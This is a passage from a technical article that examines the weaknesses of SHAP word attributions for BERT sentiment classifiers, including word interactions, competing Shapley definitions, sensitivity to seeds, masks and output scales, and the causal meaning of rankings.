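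| Words shown | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| bad | −2 |
| not bad | +1 |

If "not" is added first, it changes the score by −1. If it is added second, it raises the score from −2 to +1, a change of +3. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, 1. "Bad" changes the score by −2 if added first and by +2 if added second, so its value is 0, even though it is the more negative word by itself. The two values add up to 1, as efficiency requires.

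A word with a SHAP value of zero can still change the output a great deal. The null-player property guarantees only that a word that never changes the output gets zero. Here, "bad" moves the score by two points whichever word is added first, but the two changes are in opposite directions and cancel.

Someone who asks what "bad" does could mean several things. They might mean its effect on its own, which is to lower the score by 2, or its effect when added to "not", which is to raise the score by 2, from −1 to 1. They might also want to know what would have happened if the reviewer had written "good" instead. The four scores can't answer that, because SHAP only hides words and never tries other ones.

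Defenders of SHAP can answer that removing a word from the finished text can also miss its importance, as the redundant adjectives in "great, superb and beautiful" showed. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats two kinds of explanation as equally valid. Shapley values describe a word's average importance in a neighbourhood of the text, while the smallest set of words sufficient for the prediction describes the text in isolation. This seems right, but most people who look at a coloured review probably don't know they are seeing the first kind.

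Averaging the SHAP values for "bad" over a corpus would mix the zeros it gets in "not bad" with the −2 it gets as a plain complaint. The average could then describe neither use, as happened with "but".

### Interactions between words

The missing information is the interaction, the part of the score that neither word produces alone:

v(not bad) − v(not) − v(bad) + v(nothing) = 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4

The Shapley value gives each word its own effect plus half of this interaction. That makes −1 + 2 = 1 for "not" and −2 + 2 = 0 for "bad". An interaction index reports the 4 separately. In a longer text of n tokens, the interaction between tokens i and j can depend on which other words are visible, so the Shapley interaction index averages it over the subsets S of the other tokens:

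I(i, j) = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) )

The shapiq library computes a version called k-SII, which also adjusts the single-word numbers so that the word and pair effects still add up to the full output. For "not bad" it would give −1 and −2 for the words and +4 for the pair, which describes the classifier much better than 1 and 0. For the six-word sentence "I really loved this amazing film", the library's example estimates 6 word effects and 15 pair effects and draws them as a network.

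*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a real sentence with the same difficulty, "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes the classifier's prediction from positive to negative. Methods that give one number per word assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", so a word ranking built from such sentences would list "fails" as a positive word.

Kang and colleagues say that earlier interaction methods require too much computation at about 20 inputs because the number of possible interactions grows so fast. Their method, SPEX, relies on the observation that only a few interactions are large. It uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal, to choose which words to mask, then decodes the large interactions from the model's outputs. They tested it on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier and, for questions about longer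 passages, on a generative Llama model. To score each method, they used its explanation to predict the model's output for 10,000 random maskings of each text. On long inputs, SPEX's predictions were up to 20% better than those of methods that score words individually.

Their formula gives roughly 25,000 classifier runs for a hundred-word review, about eleven times as many as SHAP's rule of thumb for KernelSHAP. A successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), needs fewer.

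So a researcher can now find interactions in texts of realistic length, but turning them into a word list is still hard. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. A vocabulary of 5,000 words has about 12.5 million pairs, and nearly all of them occur once or never in an ordinary test set, so corpus averages for pairs would be even noisier than those for rare single words. The same two words can also interact differently in different sentences, as "not" and "bad" do in "not bad" and "not only slow but bad".

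The methods even assign different sizes to the same interaction. SPEX describes the model with a Fourier transform, which gives the interaction in "not bad" a coefficient of 1 instead of 4. Perhaps the most practical compromise is to treat a few frequent phrases as single players and rank them alongside the words, but someone has to choose the phrases.

### Additive credit for a model that doesn't add

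Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Shapley values make intuitive sense for models that add up separate contributions, but not in general. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is what most people would mean by its contribution.

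Kumar and colleagues' counterexample is a model that multiplies its features together. If the features are independent and average zero, the expected output is zero unless every feature is known, so every feature gets the same SHAP value. With inputs of 100, 1 and 0.01, the output is 1 and each feature gets a third. They trace this to the additivity property, which they consider a mathematical convenience with little justification as a rule for explanations.

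The example loses some of its force with text because a token has no magnitude and is either visible or masked. The nearest equivalent is a phrase that affects the classifier only when it is complete, such as a five-word idiom. Each word then gets a fifth of the effect, which seems fair, because hiding any one of them would undo it. Averaging the value for "the" in the idiom with the values for every other "the" in the corpus is where the problem arises.

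BERT is not an additive model. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024), Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer without position information can't give each token a fixed score and add up the scores. Attention combines tokens with weights that sum to 1, so "great great" produces the same weighted average as "great", whereas an additive model would count the word twice. They also show that one BERT film-review classifier's log-odds for two joined passages do not equal the sum of its log-odds for the separate passages.

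The proof compares texts of different lengths, but SHAP's placeholders keep the length fixed. At a fixed length, a transformer that attends equally to every token could in principle be additive, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the texts SHAP uses. This hardly matters in practice, because a classifier that handles "not bad" correctly can't be additive.

Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM as a replacement. It gives each token two scores, one for its effect alone and one for how much weight it gets beside other tokens. The predicted log-odds is the weighted average of the first scores. This fits how attention works, but it fails on "not bad". If the two words score −1 and −2 alone, their weighted average must lie between those values, so it can't reach +1 for the phrase.

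Kumar and colleagues also draw on research into how people explain things to each other. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of a particular alternative they have in mind. For BERT, the Shapley values for a text explain why the output differs from the output for a row of placeholders. Hardly anyone asking why a review was classified as positive has that alternative in mind.

One of their examples, from the philosopher Peter Lipton, is a beetle that grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. Temperature is the better explanation because it is necessary and neither mutation is. They see this preference as fundamentally at odds with dividing the credit. But the conflict looks milder when the Shapley values are calculated. For a beetle with both mutations, the values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, so temperature still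 ranks first.

Their worry about readers has better support. In a study they cite, Kaur and colleagues found that many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represented but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Defenders can fairly blame the data scientists' training rather than SHAP, but if professionals misread the numbers, teachers who get a word list from a classifier probably will too.

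### One model, many Shapley values

The Shapley value is unique only after someone decides what the model outputs when some features are missing. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) compare several ways of deciding this and show that they can give very different results for the same model.

Lundberg and Lee defined the payoff as the model's expected output given the visible features. Suppose a model squares a feature y and ignores a feature x. In one very rare row of the data, both are 5. In all other rows, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, equally often. The average output is about 2.5. The output for the rare row is 25, and x being 5 means that y is 5 too. Each feature therefore gets half of the 22.5 difference between that output and the average, although the model never uses x. The same happened with real data on diabetes patients, where a linear model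 ignored seven of ten features and the method gave all seven some credit.

Sundararajan and Najmi recommend Baseline Shapley, which replaces each missing feature with its value in one fixed reference input. SHAP does this with BERT, using a string of mask tokens as the reference. A token that the classifier ignores therefore gets zero if the values are computed exactly. This part of the critique applies to many uses of SHAP on tabular data but not to the word rankings discussed here.

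"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" proves that Baseline Shapley is the only method with a certain list of properties. Some of these, such as giving the same result in Celsius and Fahrenheit, don't apply to words. For a text classifier, Shapley's original theorem is enough to establish a unique set of attributions once the researcher has chosen the placeholder, the output scale and the units to hide. Different choices can give different attributions, and the placeholder can create texts unlike any BERT was trained on.

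Sundararajan and Najmi also found an error in Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem, which wrongly left out symmetry as implied by the other properties. One can add the words in a single fixed order and credit each word with the change it makes. This method satisfies efficiency, consistency and the rule about words that have no effect, but it doesn't give Shapley values. For "truly great film" in reading order, it gives 0.05, 0.35 and 0.05 instead of 0.078, 0.338 and 0.033.

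Adding symmetry to the list makes the theorem true, but requiring symmetry is a choice. Any fixed order would be arbitrary for the columns of a table, whereas a sentence already has an order. Someone who wanted to know how each word changes the classifier's prediction as a person reads along might reasonably prefer the second set of numbers.

### Predicting what happens when an input changes

The most general of the critiques is a theorem by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers SHAP and any other attribution method that satisfies efficiency (they call it completeness) and a weak form of additivity. It applies when someone uses an attribution to infer how the model would respond to a change in a feature.

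A rule might use a feature's attribution to judge whether a model's output rises or falls as that feature increases. Any such rule that correctly identifies every rising model at least 80% of the time will correctly identify some falling models at most 20% of the time. Ignoring the attribution and guessing "rising" at random in 80% of cases would do equally well. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the input but get the same attribution, because differences in their behaviour further away offset the differences near it.

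The theorem assumes that the feature is a number that can vary continuously around its present value, that the reference data include values further away, and that the model could be almost any function, including a piecewise linear one. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof could be adapted to features with a limited set of values, provided there are more than a few. A token in SHAP has only two states, visible and masked, so the theorem doesn't apply as it stands. A second invented classifier shows that the same reasoning still works for tokens.

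| Words shown | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | +1 |
| bad | −2 | 0 |
| not bad | +1 | +1 |
| **SHAP value of "not"** | **1** | **1** |
| **SHAP value of "bad"** | **0** | **0** |

Deleting "bad" from the phrase changes A's score from +1 to −1 and leaves B's unchanged, but the two classifiers have the same SHAP values. SHAP values reveal even less about the effect of replacing "bad" with another word, since the classifier could give "not good" any score without changing the SHAP values for "not bad".

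The "no better than guessing" result describes the worst case, and a fine-tuned BERT model is not an arbitrary function. The deletion tests described earlier show that, on such a model, SHAP does much better than guessing at finding words whose removal changes the output.

Real models might be better behaved than the theorem allows, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and tested whether SHAP could predict the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP's predictions were close to guessing in almost all cases. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. They didn't test text, where a word can't be changed by 10%.

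They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. They calculate that checking whether an image model responds to a ten-pixel watermark could take about 20,000 runs, but text often needs far fewer. To find out what happens without "bad", a researcher deletes it and runs the classifier once, and trying 50 replacements takes 50 runs. SHAP is more useful for choosing which words to try.

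### Irrelevant words at the top

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with a logic-based definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. They show that an irrelevant feature can get the largest Shapley value.

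Their example has four features that are each 0 or 1. The output is 1 if the fourth feature is 1 and exactly two of the first three are 1, and 0 otherwise. When all four features are 1, the first three alone guarantee an output of 0, so the fourth is irrelevant, but it ranks first by SHAP value.

Huang and Marques-Silva average over both possible values of each missing feature. SHAP for text masks missing words instead, so it is worth redoing their calculation with every missing feature set to 0, as the equivalent of a mask.

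| Treatment of missing features | Features 1, 2 and 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 0 and 1 | −0.12 each | 0.17 |
| Always set to 0 | −0.083 each | 0.25 |

The problem remains after the change and is slightly worse. "Not bad" is another example. If the classifier predicts only "positive" or "negative", neither word alone guarantees "positive", so both are relevant, but "bad" has a SHAP value of zero.

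These examples are correct, but calling the fourth feature irrelevant makes them sound more damaging than they are. The model does use that feature, which decides the output when exactly two of the first three are 1. It is irrelevant only in the sense that this particular prediction can be guaranteed without it. SHAP includes the other situations in its average, as it is supposed to.

It is also unclear how often such cases arise. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that they exist for logical functions with any number of features above a small minimum. For at least 249 of the 65,536 functions of four features, an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero SHAP value. They describe this bound as loose, so the true share may be much higher, but no one has measured how often this happens in a fine-tuned BERT model. Later work, including *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024),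 extends the examples to models whose output changes gradually with the input. The problem is therefore not limited to logical functions, though these models were also constructed to show it.

The logical definition also has difficulties with language. If the other words in a review can be replaced with any tokens in BERT's vocabulary, some combination will nearly always change the prediction. Almost the entire text would then have to stay fixed to guarantee the prediction, so almost every word would count as relevant.

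### Changing the game

At first the critics blamed the Shapley value itself. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests ignoring some sets of features when assigning importance. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) instead attributes the problem to the payoff, v(S), so one can keep the Shapley formula and change what v(S) measures. The new v(S) is 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and 0 if they are not. A feature then gets a score of zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

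For "not bad", only the complete phrase is sufficient for "positive", so each word gets 0.5, which is arguably better than 1 and 0. But the new values are never negative, because adding a word to a sufficient set can't make it insufficient. They therefore can't show that a word pushed against the prediction, and they don't reflect how confident the classifier was, although a ranking of words for and against a class needs both kinds of information.

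In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) describe nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the new values. They compared its rankings with SHAP's on ten tables and a set of handwritten digits, using a score from 0 to 1 that mostly reflects the top three features. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", but their results are more mixed. The average overlap was 0.84 for iris flowers and about 0.7 for a small logical function, but 0.2 or less for several larger tables and zero for the digits. Low agreement doesn't show which method is better, because the two measure different things. None of the models tested classified text.

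According to *The Explanation Game* (2025), the new game requires only a way to decide whether a set of features is sufficient. This is difficult for BERT because no one can check every possible text, so nuSHAP would have to look for counterexamples in a sample. If the sample consisted of 2,000 versions of a review, each with a random half of its tokens masked, a given set of eleven tokens would be fully visible in about one of them. Most larger sets would count as sufficient only because no version in the sample showed all their tokens. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) offers another family of measures, developed for database queries, as candidates to replace SHAP's, but these also start from yes-or-no functions.

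*The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when equally good models rank two strongly correlated features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models, and order every pair of features. This suggests that no new game will settle every disagreement about rankings. The result applies to any attribution method and needs no assumption about masks. For two words that nearly always occur together, like those in the Finnish greeting "Arvoisa puhemies", it may be more accurate to rank them as tied.

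## Whether the ranking survives a new seed, a new mask or a new output scale

A researcher who ranks words with SHAP has to choose a seed for training the classifier, a placeholder for hidden words and a scale for the output. These choices have nothing to do with what makes a film review positive. If different choices change the top 20 words, the ranking partly depends on the researcher's settings.

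A ranking that changes with the seed, mask or output scale is a bigger problem for people who treat it as a description of the classifier than for people who use it to find words to investigate. Someone who investigates a word that drops out of the ranking under the next seed loses a few minutes of reading. But anyone who reports that a classifier relies on "therefore" presumably means that it does so whichever mask the software used.

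Fine-tuning with a new seed produces a different classifier, which may rely on different words, whereas a new mask or output scale changes only what SHAP measures.

### Two classifiers that differ only in their starting weights

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test of how a new seed affects SHAP attributions, in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They used financial news headlines, single sentences from film reviews, whole IMDb reviews, and biographies labelled with one of 28 professions. For each dataset, they built classifiers on BERT, RoBERTa and the compressed versions of both, giving 16 combinations of dataset and model. They trained each classifier twice, with different random starting weights in the layers on top of the pretrained network. A third version had random weights in those layers and no training.

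They ran KernelSHAP on 1,000 test texts per dataset and compared the top quarter of tokens in each text:

overlap = tokens in both lists / tokens in either list

This measure, the Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. Two lists of 25 tokens that share 20 have a similarity of 20/30, or 67%, even though 80% of each list matches. Two random lists of 25 tokens from a hundred-token text would have a similarity of about 14%.

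They also replaced tokens with a placeholder, starting from the top of SHAP's ranking, until the prediction changed. The results for BERT were:

| | Headlines | Film-review sentences | IMDb reviews | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction from both trained models | 88% | 94% | 98% | 95% |
| Tokens removed before the prediction changed, SHAP order | 60% | 22% | 10% | 15% |
| Tokens removed before the prediction changed, random order | 72% | 61% | 58% | 51% |
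| Overlap between the two trained models | 57% | 63% | 68% | 72% |
| Overlap between a trained and the untrained model | 25% | 23% | 15% | 32% |

Over all 16 combinations, the overlap averaged 65% between two trained models and 29% between a trained and an untrained one. The second average falls to 25% without RoBERTa on IMDb reviews, where the overlap was 85% and the untrained model apparently gave every review the same class.

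An overlap of 65% means that the two models share nearly four-fifths of their top tokens. This is much better than chance, but poor for two classifiers that almost always predict the same label. The overlap might be lower with ordinary fine-tuning. Zafar and colleagues adjusted at most the last two layers of the pretrained network, so their paired models shared most of their weights.

### Why SHAP does better on one test than on the other

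Of the four methods in the study, only SHAP clearly distinguished trained from untrained models. For the simplest gradient method, the average overlap was 68% between two trained models and 69% between a trained and an untrained one. SHAP uses only the classifier's outputs, and random weights in the top layers scramble those outputs, so the SHAP values change too.

The same dependence on outputs explains why two trained models get different rankings. Training makes them agree on complete texts, which have labels, but not on the thousands of partly masked texts that SHAP also runs them on. Suppose two classifiers both give "great fun" a probability of 0.95 and a fully masked text 0.50. The first gives "great" alone 0.90 and "fun" alone 0.60, and the second does the reverse. In the first classifier, "great" has a SHAP value of 0.375 and "fun" has 0.075. In the second, the values are swapped.

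Redundancy makes this kind of disagreement likely, as Zafar and colleagues suggest. A favourable review usually contains several words of praise, and a classifier can get the label right by relying on any of them.

They also criticize SHAP because its ranking beat a random order on most of the untrained models. On IMDb reviews, the untrained BERT classifier changed its prediction after 9% of the tokens were removed in SHAP's order, compared with 42% in random order. This criticism seems unfair if SHAP is judged as a description of a model, because an untrained classifier still responds to some words more than others, and SHAP found them. But the result shows that a good score on a deletion test is not evidence that the classifier has learned anything about its task.

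### Sampling error, and scoring sentences instead of tokens

KernelSHAP draws its subsets at random, so two runs on the same classifier can also disagree. In *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues ran it ten times on each text and measured the overlap between runs for tokens and for whole sentences. For BERT on IMDb reviews, the overlap was a median of 62 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens. Overlap can't exceed 100%, so the median for tokens was at most 38%.

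That is well below the 68% between two different BERT models in the other study. The gap would be very strange if the software had drawn fresh subsets for each model. Perhaps it drew the same subsets for both, which gave the two sets of SHAP values similar sampling errors. If so, the 68% overstates how well two independent analyses would agree. The two studies may also have differed in other ways.

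Scoring sentences instead of tokens removes most of the sampling error because a review has few sentences. A review of ten sentences has 1,024 subsets, and SHAP's rule of thumb allows 2,068 runs, enough to try every subset. On some data, scoring sentences also makes the rankings more consistent between seeds. In 53% of IMDb reviews, two BERT models with different seeds had exactly the same top quarter of sentences, which never happened with tokens. On film reviews and medical abstracts, overlap between seeds was 5 to 22 points higher with sentences for all four encoders. On Wikipedia articles labelled as promotional or neutral, however, it was 4 to 25 points higher with tokens.

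The software has to hide and show whole sentences to get the benefit. Summing the SHAP values of a sentence's tokens often gave results that varied more between runs than the individual token values did.

It is less clear that highlighting sentences helps readers. People labelling film reviews were right 87% of the time with no highlighting, 84% with the top sentences highlighted and 80% with the top tokens highlighted. On the Wikipedia articles, the figures were 62%, 65% and 61%. The difference between sentences and tokens was not statistically significant on either dataset after correction for multiple comparisons. Sentences are also useless for a corpus ranking, because hardly any occur twice.

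### A hundred French classifiers

In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French model related to BERT, to tell news from opinion. They trained 100 copies on the same 8,000 newspaper articles, changing only the seed. They then examined ten excerpts of 69 to 129 tokens. All 100 models made the same prediction on eight of them.

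They scored tokens with layerwise relevance propagation, not SHAP. This method always returns the same scores for the same model and text, so any variation comes from retraining. To measure agreement, they correlated each model's scores with the average of the other models' scores, then averaged the correlations.

Agreement was lowest for each model's single top token and rose as more tokens were included. In four excerpts plotted in detail, the correlation levelled off at 0.4 to 0.5 after around 20 tokens for opinion pieces, and at 0.6 to 0.8 after around 60 tokens for news. Much of the agreement is therefore about which words matter little. This is awkward for word rankings, since readers mostly look at the top words.

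The single-token measure can exaggerate small differences between models, though. If two words are nearly tied, and half the models rank one first while half rank the other first, the correlation is only about 0.7. The 42 people who marked the words behind their own decisions also agreed less on the top word than on all the words, but their agreement dropped much less than the models' did.

### A difference between models or an error of the method?

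When models fine-tuned with different seeds give different word rankings, either the models rely on different words or the ranking is wrong for at least one of them. With exact SHAP values, different rankings always reflect a difference between the models. By the additivity property, subtracting one model's SHAP values from the other's gives the SHAP values of the difference between their outputs. If the two models had the same output for every masked version of a text, those values would all be zero. Estimated values can also differ because of sampling error, which a researcher can check by running SHAP again on the same model.

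Layerwise relevance propagation gives no such guarantee, because it works through the internal weights. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) tested it on a task with a known answer. They wrote 10,000 ten-word sentences in which one class always contained "John" and the other "James", and compared 100 RoBERTa models that all classified every test sentence correctly. The models' explanations agreed almost perfectly and gave nearly all the credit to the name.

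They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. No word in those sentences indicates the class, but the method still has to assign credit to some word. SHAP has the same problem, because it can only credit words that are present.

So the method's scores don't vary randomly when one word decides the class. On a harder task, the variation probably comes at least partly from the models, though the method could still be unreliable when the class depends on many weak words.

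One excerpt in the CamemBERT study shows a real difference between models. All 42 human readers labelled it opinion, but 57 of the 100 classifiers labelled it news. Those 57 put the most weight on "autorise" ("authorises"), the main verb of the only quotation in the text. The other 43 put the most weight on "raison", from an expression meaning "to be right to". The two groups' top words barely overlapped, as expected for models that classified the text differently.

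High agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a ranking is good, since ranking words by length would give the same result for every seed. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, compared ten BERT models and found that their own method, ALTI, was more consistent across seeds than gradient methods. ALTI traces how tokens mix inside the network but leaves out the classification layer, so it can't give separate scores for each class. Some of its consistency may come from leaving out that layer, which varies between seeds.

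The number of passes through the training data (epochs) is arbitrary too. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, tracked gradient-based attributions over five epochs and reports that they stabilised at the third in every run. The definition of stabilisation almost guarantees this result, because it uses the first pair of consecutive changes whose average is no higher than the median of all the changes. Five epochs have only four changes between them, and if these shrink steadily, the rule always picks the third epoch. The attributions did change less after the early epochs, but the result is weak evidence that they stabilised at the third epoch in particular.

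### Averaging over seeds

*The Attribution Impossibility* recommends averaging the SHAP values of several retrained models and reporting a tie when two features still can't be separated. Let Δ be the average gap between two features' scores and σ the standard deviation of that gap from one retraining to the next. The number of models needed is then about:

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

The constant is 1.645 squared, which corresponds to a 5% chance of getting the order wrong if the differences follow a normal distribution. If two words' mean SHAP values differ by 0.05 on average and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.10 across models, it takes 11 models to rank them. If the average difference is 0.01 with the same standard deviation, it takes 271. The experiments in *The Attribution Impossibility* mostly concern tabular data, but the formula uses only the average difference and its standard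 deviation.

By the additivity of Shapley values, a ranking averaged over seeds exactly describes a classifier that averages the models' outputs, rather than any one of the models. That is enough for a researcher who wants to know what training on this data usually produces, but explaining a classifier already in use requires that classifier's own ranking, even if its seed is unusual.

### A new mask

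The earlier example "I like this movie." shows how much the placeholder can matter. In SHAP's documentation, the software hides "like this" from a DistilBERT classifier in two different ways.

| Text given to the classifier | Logit for "positive" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 5.16 | 0.994 |
| "like this" replaced by two mask tokens | 0.60 | 0.646 |
| "like this" replaced by a single "..." | 4.22 | 0.985 |

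Hiding the two words lowers the logit by 4.56 with mask tokens and by 0.94 with the dots. In probabilities, the drops are 0.349 and 0.009, respectively, about a fortyfold difference. The example changes two settings at once, since the dots also merge neighbouring gaps into one. It covers only one of the many comparisons that go into a SHAP value, and the documentation doesn't show the SHAP values that would result. Still, a ranking seems unlikely to be immune to differences this large.

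Neither score is obviously correct. A person who saw only "I ... movie." couldn't tell whether the writer liked it, so 0.646 looks more sensible than 0.985, but the classifier never learned how to handle sentences with missing words.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains why the seed matters, using the example of a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking any of these words leaves only a mask token, which never occurs in the training data, so the model's output for it depends largely on things like the starting weights. Suppose two models trained with different seeds both give "adequate" a probability of 0.5, but the first gives the mask token 0.3 and the second gives it 0.6. "Adequate" then has a SHAP value of 0.2 in the first model and −0.1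 in the second.

Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an attribution to reflect what a model learned from data, but here it partly reflects chance. The attributions are correct in the sense that the model does give those outputs, but few readers of a word list want to know what a classifier outputs for strings of placeholders.

SHAP relies heavily on such strings because it hides half the tokens on average, while BERT's pretraining hid only about 15%. Pham and colleagues tested BERT classifiers on three tasks and found that deleting a single token lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points, while deleting about half, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26. Some of that loss is expected, since anyone would do worse with half the words missing.

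Hase and colleagues separated the two causes by removing the same random tokens in five different ways and comparing the accuracy of ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models. Each method removed the same information, so any difference in accuracy came from the method itself. Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and with a setting that stops the network from attending to the removed tokens. Replacing a token's vector with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more on film-review sentences. This is a good reason to prefer the mask token, SHAP's usual choice for BERT, over an arbitrary string such as "...".

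Hase and colleagues also propose training the classifier on masked texts. Each text appears twice in its batch, once complete and once with most tokens hidden. This improved accuracy on texts with hidden tokens by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average. Because the method produces a new classifier, it doesn't help explain one that is already trained. They also don't promise that it entirely removes the influence of the seed.

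### Filling the gaps with likely words

Another way to avoid gaps is to have BERT replace each hidden word with a plausible one. The main flaw, as we saw in the earlier example "a good stepping stone", is that words BERT can guess get almost no credit. Such words are common, as Pham and colleagues found that BERT guessed the missing word correctly in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the dataset.

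Filling many gaps at once can also introduce new sentiment. If BERT completes "a ... film" with "great", the classifier responds to praise that the reviewer never wrote. This may be why the accuracy of filling gaps was often more than 10 points below that of the best method in the comparison of five removal methods.

Replacing removed words with natural-looking text can help, but it evidently doesn't guarantee a better attribution. When Pham and colleagues used BERT's suggestions as replacements in LIME, the resulting rankings did slightly better in tests that delete the top words and retrain the classifier, but they matched the words that people had highlighted slightly less well.

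### A new output scale

SHAP's documentation shows attributions for the same film review in both probabilities and logits. The review compares a science-fiction series with others and contains the phrase "as Babylon 5 is".

| | Credit in probabilities | Credit in logits |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.268 | 1.422 |
| "as Babylon 5 is" | 0.068 | 1.206 |
| Phrase as a share of "good" | 25% | 85% |

The classifier, the text and the mask are the same in both columns. The change comes from saturation, which means that a given step in the logit changes the probability less when the probability is near 0 or 1. Raising the logit from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising the logit from 2.5 to 3.5 raises the probability only from 0.92 to 0.97.

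A word that mostly makes a difference when the output is already high therefore gets a small attribution in probabilities. In the documentation's second review, whose probability of "positive" is 0.98, "Worth" has the largest attribution in magnitude in probabilities (0.164), ahead of the first "but" (−0.114). In logits, "but" (−1.739) ranks ahead of "Worth" (1.247). Presumably "but" lowers the output mostly when the praise around it is unmasked, and the probability is then close to its ceiling.

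Some small values even change sign. In the first review, "think" gets 0.006 in probabilities and −0.09 in logits.

The output scale also affects SHAP values averaged over a corpus. Suppose a word always adds 1 to the logit, whatever surrounds it. In a text with a base value of 0.50 and no other influential words, its SHAP value in probabilities is 0.231. If the text also has a phrase that adds 2.5 to the logit, the word's value drops to 0.139, the average of its effect with the phrase hidden and its effect with the phrase visible. A word used mainly in glowing reviews will therefore rank lower in probabilities than an equally strong word used mainly in lukewarm ones, although the two would tie in logits.

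SHAP values add up to the correct total in both logits and probabilities, because efficiency holds on either scale. SHAP's documentation recommends logits because probabilities aren't additive, but mistakenly adds that the conversion makes the values sum correctly to the output.

On the logit scale, a rise in probability from 0.99 to 0.999 counts for as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.91, although the first would hardly ever affect a decision. Logits are better for showing how strongly each word counts as evidence for the classifier, and probabilities for showing how far a word moves the output that users see.

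The scale also affects which groups PartitionExplainer splits, as happened earlier with "clever but hardly profound". In the first review, it kept "as Babylon 5 is" as one group when the output was in logits but split it in two when the output was in probabilities. Lists for the two scales can therefore differ even in which words have their own values.

### A protocol for checking a ranking

None of these studies measured how much a corpus-wide SHAP ranking from BERT changes with all three settings. A researcher can find out for a particular classifier as follows:

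1. Fine-tune the model with at least five seeds on the same training texts. Check that the versions are about equally accurate and how often their predictions agree.
2. Run SHAP twice on one of the models, with different random subsets. If the two lists differ much, increase the number of runs before comparing anything else. PartitionExplainer doesn't draw random subsets, so compare a normal run with one that has a much larger budget.
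3. Compute SHAP values for every model with two placeholders, such as the mask token and the token for unknown words.
4. Do this in both probabilities and logits. KernelSHAP can use the same classifier outputs for both, so the second scale costs almost nothing.
5. Make a top-20 list for each combination, using the same texts and frequency filter. Five seeds, two masks and two scales give 20 lists.
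6. Compare lists that differ in only one setting, and report the typical overlap for seeds, masks and scales separately. Two lists with 14 words in common have an overlap of 14/26, or 54%.
7. Publish the ranking with a count beside each word of how many of the 20 lists include it. If a word appears only with certain seeds, attribute it to those models. If it appears only with one mask or scale, name that setting wherever the word is discussed.

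## Whether a high-ranked word causes the prediction or the label

Suppose "terrible" ranks high for the class "unfavourable" in a classifier of restaurant reviews. People may take the ranking as evidence for three different causal claims:

- The masking claim: hiding "terrible" changes the classifier's output, on average over versions of the review with other words hidden.
- The editing claim: rewriting a real review without "terrible" would change the classifier's prediction.
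- The world claim: what "terrible" expresses, such as a bad meal, causes the low rating.

SHAP tests the masking claim. This is a causal claim about the model, because the software hides the word and records how the output changes. The editing claim is about complete, natural sentences rather than masked ones. The world claim is about restaurants and diners, and its truth doesn't depend on the classifier.

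### When either of two words is enough

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "terrible", "awful" or both, and 0 otherwise. In a review with both words, whichever word joins first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each word therefore has a SHAP value of:

½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5

Deleting either "terrible" or "awful" alone leaves the output at 1, because the other word is still there. The output drops to 0 only if both are deleted. The masking claim is true of each word even though the editing claim is false. With ten such words, each would get an attribution of 0.1, and the writer would have to delete all ten to change the prediction.

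Averaging SHAP values over a corpus doesn't solve the problem, because deleting two words with the same mean can have different effects. A word that always appears beside a synonym, as here, has a mean SHAP value of 0.5, although deleting it never changes a prediction. A word that decides the prediction alone in half its texts and does nothing in the rest also has a mean of 0.5, but deleting it changes the prediction in half of those texts.

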